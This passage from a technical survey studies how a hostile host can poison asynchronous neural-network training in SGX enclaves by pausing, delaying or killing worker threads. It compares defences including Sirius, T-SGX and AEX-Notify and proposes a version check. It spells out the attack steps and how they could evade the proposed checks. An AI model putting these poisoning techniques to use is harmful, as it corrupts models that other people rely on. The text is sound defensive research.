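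The threat model of Sirius excludes the attacker that asynchronous poisoning requires. Tarkhani and Madhavapeddy assume an attacker in ordinary user programs, trust the host's operating system, and exclude side channels. In their prototype, which runs on a small ARM board, the Linux kernel schedules the enclave threads. They expect that the design could move to Intel machines, with either the hypervisor or a dedicated SGX enclave as the monitor. If the hypervisor were the monitor, the user would have to trust it too.

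Tarkhani's Cambridge thesis, *Secure Programming with Dispersed Compartments*, presents a later version of Sirius for ARM and x86-64 that can take privileges away from the host kernel when needed. That brings its threat model closer to SGX's. Removing privileges would help against poisoning only if the kernel also lost control over scheduling, because a kernel that can no longer read or change an enclave's labels can still leave a worker waiting. The thesis's abstract mentions neither scheduling nor asynchronous poisoning.

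*Information Flow Tracking for Heterogeneous Compartmentalized Software* (Tarkhani and Madhavapeddy, 2023) presents Deluminator, the successor to Sirius, which is designed for programs that combine several kinds of isolation. Deluminator tracks information flows among ordinary processes, SGX enclaves, TrustZone applications and compartments within a process, and lets developers audit violations afterwards. Its overhead averages 7 to 29%.

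The Deluminator paper cites *Game of Threads* but makes no claim about the attack in its abstract. Nobody seems to have published a test of Sirius or Deluminator against asynchronous poisoning, or an argument that either would stop it.

The most explicit claim of protection is in a table in the survey by Mo and colleagues, which lists Deluminator among systems that protect against model poisoning. The same row marks training as "not available" and gives the use case as inference on a client's device, so the claim does not cover a model during training. For a finished model, it can mean at most that an outsider cannot tamper with the weights or the code that uses them.

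The survey also uses "model poisoning" mainly to mean federated-learning clients sending wrong updates. About twenty other systems in the table have the same entry, including Chiron, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider vulnerable to all three of their attacks. Mo and colleagues note that developers usually support such claims with a security analysis rather than a standard metric of protection. The entry is therefore weak evidence even for the attacks it refers to.

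### The attack step by step

The table shows how flow tracking and labels of the kind used in Sirius would apply to an asynchronous training program. Its entries are inferred from how these systems work, because no experiment has tested the systems on such a program. The first two rows show other ways to interfere with training, for comparison.

| Action | Adversary in the host application | Adversary in the operating system |
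|---|---|---|
| Call the enclave from an unauthorised thread | Blocked | Blocked only if the kernel cannot forge labels |
| Write to memory shared with the enclave | Blocked for threads without the right label | Blocked only if the kernel cannot forge labels |
| See which images a worker reads | No page faults to observe | Not covered |
| Pause a worker | Not covered if the worker depends on a thread the adversary controls | Not covered |
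| Let the worker apply an outdated update | Not covered | Not covered |
| End the worker after a harmful update | Harder, and only partly covered | Not covered |

Labels are most useful against the weaker adversary. They stop a rogue thread in the host application from calling the training enclave, overwriting a batch in shared memory or posing as a worker. If the training code has a flaw that such a thread could exploit, Sirius may stop the attack even though the flaw remains, which a lock or a race detector would not do.

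The protection has gaps even here. The program needs a host thread to fetch batches for a worker, so that thread has the correct taint labels. An adversary who controls the thread can delay its reply until the learning rate has dropped twice, then deliver a genuine batch. Flow rules that forbid certain messages cannot prevent this delay.

An adversary without any authorised thread could try to slow a worker down by crowding its processor core. The threat model of Sirius allows attackers to start new threads up to the machine's resource limits. If a worker is tied to one core and two busy threads join it, a fair scheduler gives the worker about a third of the core's time. With the learning-rate schedule used in *Game of Threads*, a worker with 43% of the core's time would still have its initial learning rate when the others finish, so a third is low enough. The adversary would still have to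 end the run at the right moment. Limits on processor time would prevent this crowding, but labels do not set such limits.

The first two rows also change if the operating system is hostile. In Sirius, the kernel creates and stores the labels of ordinary threads, so a malicious kernel could give a rogue thread whatever tags it needs. SGX would still prevent that thread from reading or writing the enclave's private memory, but Sirius would no longer restrict the thread's calls.

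Moving the labels out of the kernel's reach would restore these two protections but leave the other four rows unchanged. A pause has no sender, receiver or message for a monitor to check. When the operating system lets the worker continue, the worker, an authorised thread, carries out the harmful step itself. It multiplies a correct gradient by a learning rate from the attested code and writes the result to a model it is allowed to change. A label system would have to allow this write, because honest training consists of millions of similar ones.

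The end of the attack looks a little more like a message, because the operating system sends the worker a termination signal. A label system could stop one program from sending such a signal to another, but not the kernel from ending a process it manages. The attack again works by omission, because the updates that would have repaired the model never arrive.

### The schedule as an untrusted input

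The host chooses the schedule, so in principle the tracker should treat the schedule as an untrusted source. In asynchronous training, though, this taints the whole model.

Let two workers, A and B, both read the initial parameters θ(0). If A writes first, the model becomes

θ(1) = θ(0) − α·g_A(θ(0))

and if B writes first, it becomes

θ(1) = θ(0) − α·g_B(θ(0))

The host decides which of these happens, so the value of θ(1) depends on an untrusted choice and the tracker has to taint it. In a neural network, almost every gradient changes almost every parameter, so the taint covers practically the whole model after the first update.

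Later updates cannot remove the taint, because each one adds a correction to parameters that are already tainted. The correction is tainted too, since the worker computed it from tainted parameters. In a sparse model the taint spreads more slowly, because a parameter stays clean until its value can depend on which of two workers comes first. But if every worker processes the entire dataset, the taint soon reaches every parameter that training uses.

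A benign schedule produces the same taint as a hostile one, because the tracker records only that the host could have influenced a value. A rule against releasing tainted models would therefore block every asynchronously trained model, and an exception for these models would let poisoned ones out too. Formal work on information flow defines the ideal as non-interference, which means that untrusted inputs cannot change trusted results. Asynchronous training violates this by design, even when the operating system is honest.

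Cyclades satisfies the requirement because it fixes the order of updates, and synchronous training satisfies it apart from rounding. A sufficiently precise analysis would leave every parameter clean in both cases, confirming the protection that the training algorithm already provides.

A defender could replace the single taint bit with more information about each gradient, such as the learning rate its worker used and the number of updates the model had received when the worker read it. Before changing the model, the enclave would compare both with their current values and accept the gradient only if it is recent enough and uses the current rate. In Sirius's terms, the check would endorse the gradient by giving it the integrity tag the model requires.

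This could stop the attacks that bring back an old learning rate. But the protection comes from the limit on age and the check on the rate, which are the same staleness rules that the training-side defences use. They have the same weakness against the combined attack, in which every gradient is fairly recent. The enclave can also record a pause as a value, by reading a trusted clock or by running a handler after an interruption. A tracker can then follow that value, but the program has already detected the pause by the time the value exists.

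A hostile schedule differs from an honest one in how the host's choices relate to the data, and this relation shows only over many updates. The enclave knows the label of every image, so it could look for the relation directly. In the combined attack, 100 workers might each hold a batch of 32 with at least nine images of the target label. Their burst would contain at least 900 such images out of 3,200. In 100 honest batches there would be about 320, with a standard deviation of 17, so a simple count would expose the burst before the enclave applied it.

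Nobody seems to have tested a check like this. It would be less reliable against the focused attack, which needs only one or two biased batches that honest training could also occasionally draw. It would miss the indiscriminate attack entirely, because that attack uses ordinary batches.

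## Defences that detect or limit interruptions of enclave threads

The host interrupts enclave threads for two purposes. Short interruptions, usually page faults, reveal which images a worker is reading, and the focused and combined attacks use them to find biased batches. Longer interruptions delay a worker until its update will harm the model, and all three attacks need these in some form. The main defences against interruptions were designed to protect secrets, so they address the leak but do little to prevent the delays.

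### Hiding page faults in hardware transactions

*T-SGX* (Shih, Lee and colleagues, 2017) hides page faults from the operating system using Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), a feature of some Intel processors. A program marks the start and end of a transaction, and the processor holds back everything the program writes in between. If the transaction completes, all the writes take effect at once. If a page fault occurs, the processor discards the writes and jumps to a handler in the program without reporting the fault to the operating system, so the host does not learn which page the enclave tried to use.

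A whole program does not fit into one transaction, because any interrupt aborts the transaction and its writes must fit into the processor's first-level cache (32 KB on the chip used for T-SGX). The T-SGX compiler therefore splits the program into short blocks, most of which take 1,000 to 2,000 cycles. The code that runs between blocks is on a single page, the only page where the host can observe faults.

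After an abort, the handler retries the block and ends the program after ten consecutive failures. Shih and colleagues never saw more than three consecutive failures in normal operation. If the host made all images of one label unavailable, as in the SGX prototype of the poisoning attack, the run would stop at the first such image, and the host could not count the rest.

This protection slowed ten benchmark programs by 4% to 118%, and by 50% on average. The benchmark most similar to training, a small neural network that learns by back-propagation, fell from 45.7 to 27.3 iterations per second. Asynchronous training could fare worse, because a transaction also aborts when another core changes data it has used, and workers that share a model do this constantly. Ten such conflicts in a row would end a run even without an attack.

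T-SGX hides only page faults from the host, which can still read the accessed bits in the page tables to see which pages the enclave has used. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues add that the host has many other precise side channels.

T-SGX also does not prevent a long pause. A timer interrupt aborts the current transaction, but the processor still delivers the interrupt to the operating system. Shih and colleagues explain that the operating system could not otherwise take the processor away from a program. The host can therefore stop a worker with a timer interrupt and keep it waiting for hours. When the worker resumes, it repeats the block and normally succeeds. The handler counts one failure, however long the pause lasted.

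T-SGX also depends on TSX, which many processors no longer enable by default. Since 2021, Intel microcode updates have disabled it on many sixth- to tenth-generation Core processors, where every transaction now aborts. These include the i7-6700K, which ran both T-SGX and the prototype of the poisoning attack. Recent server chips still have TSX. The Linux kernel change *x86/tsx* (Borisov, 2025) lists several generations, from Ice Lake to Granite Rapids, that lack the last known TSX vulnerability. The change, included in Linux 7.0, enables TSX by default on unaffected machines. A hostile host can presumably still turn TSX off, but a T-SGX program would then stop after ten failures.

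### Handlers that run after an interruption

An enclave thread normally resumes exactly where it stopped, with no sign of the interruption. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) introduced an SGX extension that changes this. If an enclave opts in, the processor starts a resumed thread in a handler inside the enclave. The handler runs, then returns to the interrupted code without leaving the enclave.

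Their own handler is meant to stop single-stepping. That attack depends on manipulating the page tables so that the first instruction after resumption takes hundreds of cycles longer, which lets the timer hit it reliably. The handler works out which memory that instruction needs and loads it in advance, so the instruction finishes quickly. In tests, the timer then hit a single instruction about 4% of the time, or 22% with the most effective interference. Even at 22%, the host would need more than 3.7 million attempts on average to hit ten instructions in a row, and it would not know which attempt had worked.

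With the handler, resuming an enclave takes about 10,300 cycles instead of 6,500. At one interrupt per million cycles, this slows the program by less than 0.4%. Intel has added AEX-Notify to the SGX specification, and a microcode update can bring it to many existing processors. A remote user can check through attestation that an enclave uses it. In *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX*, Kisand and Randmets (2025) include AEX-Notify in their guide for developers. They also recommend disabling simultaneous multithreading, which lets two threads share a core. Disabling it removes one way for the host to undo the handler's preloading.

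AEX-Notify does not hide which 4 KB pages an enclave uses, so the host can count images as before. Constable and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the handler:

- It could load every sensitive page before the thread continues. The images of CIFAR-10 fill 37,500 pages, however, far more than a processor core can keep address translations for.
- It could check whether a page fault involved a page that the host had no permission to remove. This would expose the page faults in the SGX prototype, but not a host that reads the marks in the page tables. It would also not work inside a virtual machine, where the address of the faulting page is hidden.

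The published handler also assumes that threads synchronise their access to shared data, but asynchronous training deliberately avoids this. If the next instruction writes to memory, the handler first reads one byte from that address and writes the same byte back. If another worker changes the parameter between the read and the write, the handler could overwrite part of that worker's update. The damage should be negligible, because on Intel processors the affected byte is the least significant byte of the number. The handler does not do this for atomic additions such as those in the original HOGWILD!.

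AEX-Notify provides only part of what a defence against the longer pauses needs. Its handler runs once after each interruption, whether the thread waited a millisecond or a day, and the notification does not include the length of the wait.

### Cache events reported to the enclave

*SENSE*, a design presented in 2024 by Sang, Lee and colleagues, addresses attacks through the processor's caches, which a host could use if it could no longer observe page accesses. An enclave thread subscribes to events such as the removal of its data from a cache. When one occurs, the processor jumps to a handler in the enclave without involving the operating system. The handler can, for example, pin sensitive data in the cache.

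SENSE slowed programs by 1.2% when there was no attack, but it needs new processor hardware, and its prototype runs only in gem5, a processor simulator. The design also assumes that only a small part of a program runs inside the TEE, and Sang and colleagues warn that performance may suffer otherwise. In enclave training, nearly all the work happens inside the TEE, and the training set is usually too large for the caches. Ordinary training would constantly push images out of the cache, so a worker that subscribed to events for all of them would receive a great many harmless ones.

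Sang and colleagues exclude denial of service from their threat model, and with it a host that simply refuses to run a thread.

| Design | Main purpose | Measured slowdown | Hardware and availability in 2025 and 2026 | Response to one long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SGX | Hide page faults | 50% on average | Needs TSX, which Intel disabled on many older Core chips but which recent server chips have | Repeats one block |
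| AEX-Notify | Make single-stepping unreliable | Under 0.4% at one interrupt per million cycles | In the SGX specification, available to many existing chips through microcode | Runs the handler once |
| SENSE | Counter cache attacks | 1.2% without an attack | Needs new hardware, exists only in a simulator | None designed for it |

### Why a long pause looks like ordinary scheduling

Counting interruptions does not reveal an attack that holds a worker back with one long pause, because interruptions are normal. In the benchmarks of Shih and colleagues, interrupts and exceptions aborted roughly 500 transactions per second. At that rate, a worker would be interrupted about 14 million times in an eight-hour training run, and the attack would add one more interruption.

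Constable and colleagues considered having the processor postpone each interrupt until the enclave had completed a minimum number of instructions. They rejected the idea, partly because it could prevent the operating system from keeping the machine available to other programs. The delay would not have helped against poisoning, because the host could still keep the thread waiting after the postponed interrupt.

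An enclave could measure a pause if it had a reliable clock. In 2017, enclave code could not read the processor's time-stamp counter, so Shih and colleagues had to time their blocks outside SGX. Newer processors allow it, and Constable and colleagues' test enclave reads the counter directly. But privileged software can change the counter, so a hostile host could set it back before resuming a worker. A thread that keeps time by counting inside the enclave is also unreliable, because the host can pause it too.

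A clock on the user's computer would be harder to falsify. A worker could request the time before drawing its batch and again before applying its update, including a fresh random number in each request so that the host cannot reuse an old answer. The host could make the measured interval longer by delaying the answers, but could not make it shorter. Each update would require two exchanges over the network, and the host could still pause the worker after the second answer.

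Even with an exact measurement, the user could not tell why a worker was delayed, because a busy server also delays threads and there is no agreed limit to compare the delay with. For training, the length of the delay matters less than how much the model has changed in the meantime, which the enclave can measure without a clock by counting updates. The host can stop this counter only by pausing every worker that advances it, and then the delayed worker does not fall behind the others.

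### A version check after each interruption

A training program could combine such a counter with AEX-Notify. The design below is a proposal that no study has tested. The enclave keeps two shared values in its protected memory: the model's version, which is the number of updates so far, and the current stage of the learning-rate schedule. Each worker follows these steps:

```
start:
  v, s  = shared_version, shared_stage
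  batch = draw_batch()
  theta = copy(model)
  g     = gradient(theta, batch)
  if shared_version - v > R or shared_stage != s:
      discard g and go to start
  model = model - rate(s) * g
  shared_version = shared_version + 1
```

R is the largest lag the program accepts, similar to the threshold in the staleness limits above. The worker records the version before it draws its batch, so a batch also becomes too old if the host holds it for long. All additions to the version counter must be atomic, or simultaneous updates would go uncounted.

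In the indiscriminate attack, a worker paused in the first stage resumes in the third. Because its stage no longer matches the current one, it discards its gradient and continues with the current learning rate. The attack therefore cannot use the old rate to amplify its updates.

**Focused attack.** The check rejects a biased batch from an earlier stage for the same reason. The host could still delay a biased batch by up to R updates within the current stage, but the worker would apply it at the normal rate, and one update at that rate has little effect.

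The stage does not help in the combined attack, because all the gradients come from the same stage. With 100 workers, batches of 32 and a threshold of nine target images, each worker needs about 300 attempts on average to draw a suitable batch. The workers would make around 30,000 updates before all of them had one. With R at 200, nearly all the batches collected early would have expired by then.

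This last protection fails if the host knows the random seed. The host can then predict which workers are about to draw a biased batch and pause them at the line marked `start`, before they record the version. When enough workers are waiting, it releases them together. They all record the current version, draw their biased batches and apply their updates within a few steps of each other, so every check succeeds. The seed would have to be secret, unlike the constant one in the PyTorch code. The host can still choose which batches expire, as with any staleness limit.

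The host might let a worker pass the check and then pause it before it changes the model. Updating a ResNet-18 means changing about 11 million parameters, which leaves plenty of time for an interruption. One late write at the old learning rate would be enough for the focused attack.

AEX-Notify could close this gap by having its handler repeat the check after each interruption, before the worker resumes writing. If the update had become too old, the worker would abandon the rest. The part already in the model would do little harm, since it was recent when the worker wrote it.

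The handler must not leave a gap between the repeated check and the return to the worker's code. Constable and colleagues had the same problem with their preloading. They keep notifications enabled during the handler's last instructions, so an interruption there sends the thread back through the handler. Such code needs great care, because *SmashEx* showed that a host can corrupt an enclave's stack and take over its control flow by interrupting the enclave when it cannot safely handle an exception.

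A single hardware transaction could also contain both the check and the write, so that an interruption would undo both. But a transaction can write at most 32 KB, so each update of a ResNet-18 would need more than 1,300 transactions. Every change to the shared version would also abort the transactions of other workers that had just read it.

A lock is simpler and works on any SGX processor. The worker takes the lock, checks the version, changes the model and releases the lock. If the host pauses the worker while it holds the lock, no other worker can change the model or the learning-rate stage, so the update does not become any older. The host can stall training this way but cannot make a late write harmful. Workers would have to write one at a time, but they could still compute their gradients in parallel, which usually takes much longer than writing. For a single enclave with a moderate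 number of workers, a lock seems better than a special handler.

Another weakness of the handler is that the host can slow a thread without interrupting it. When Constable and colleagues disabled the caches on one core, the average time to resume an enclave and run their handler rose from about 8,000 cycles to 4.1 million. A worker slowed this way while writing would receive no notification, so it would have to repeat the check at regular intervals. With the lock, a slow write delays all workers equally.

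### Scheduling threads inside the enclave

The enclave could take over part of the scheduling with a library operating system, which provides operating-system functions inside the enclave. Gramine and Occlum are two examples for SGX. However, if each worker runs on its own enclave thread, the host still schedules those threads.

The library can also run several workers on one enclave thread and switch between them itself. The host still decides when that thread runs, but the library decides which worker runs on it. If all workers share a single thread, a pause stops them all and none falls behind. The library can switch workers after a fixed number of batches instead of on a timer, so that the host cannot influence their order. This would stop all three attacks, but only one worker could run at a time, so the program would lose the speed that asynchronous training is meant to provide.

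With several enclave threads, the host can again pause one while the others continue. The library can limit the damage by having each thread take the next batch and the current learning rate from a shared queue, instead of tying each worker to a thread. A long pause would then hold back only one batch, rather than a worker with almost 150 epochs left at the old rate. This would stop the indiscriminate attack in its usual form. A focused attack needs only one held-back batch, however, so the program would still have to check the version before writing.

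SGX may also allow a library to continue an interrupted worker on another thread of the same enclave, because that thread can read and copy the registers that the processor saved at the interruption. With AEX-Notify, the original thread would enter its handler on resumption and could find out that another thread had taken over its work. If both threads continued the same worker by mistake, they would apply its update twice. Nobody seems to have built such a scheduler for training. In a confidential virtual machine, the guest cannot move a thread off a paused virtual processor in this way.

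In all these arrangements, the host still decides how many threads run at once and for how long. It can slow individual cores, remove pages and end the whole process. A scheduler in the enclave also needs at least one running thread, which it cannot force the host to provide.
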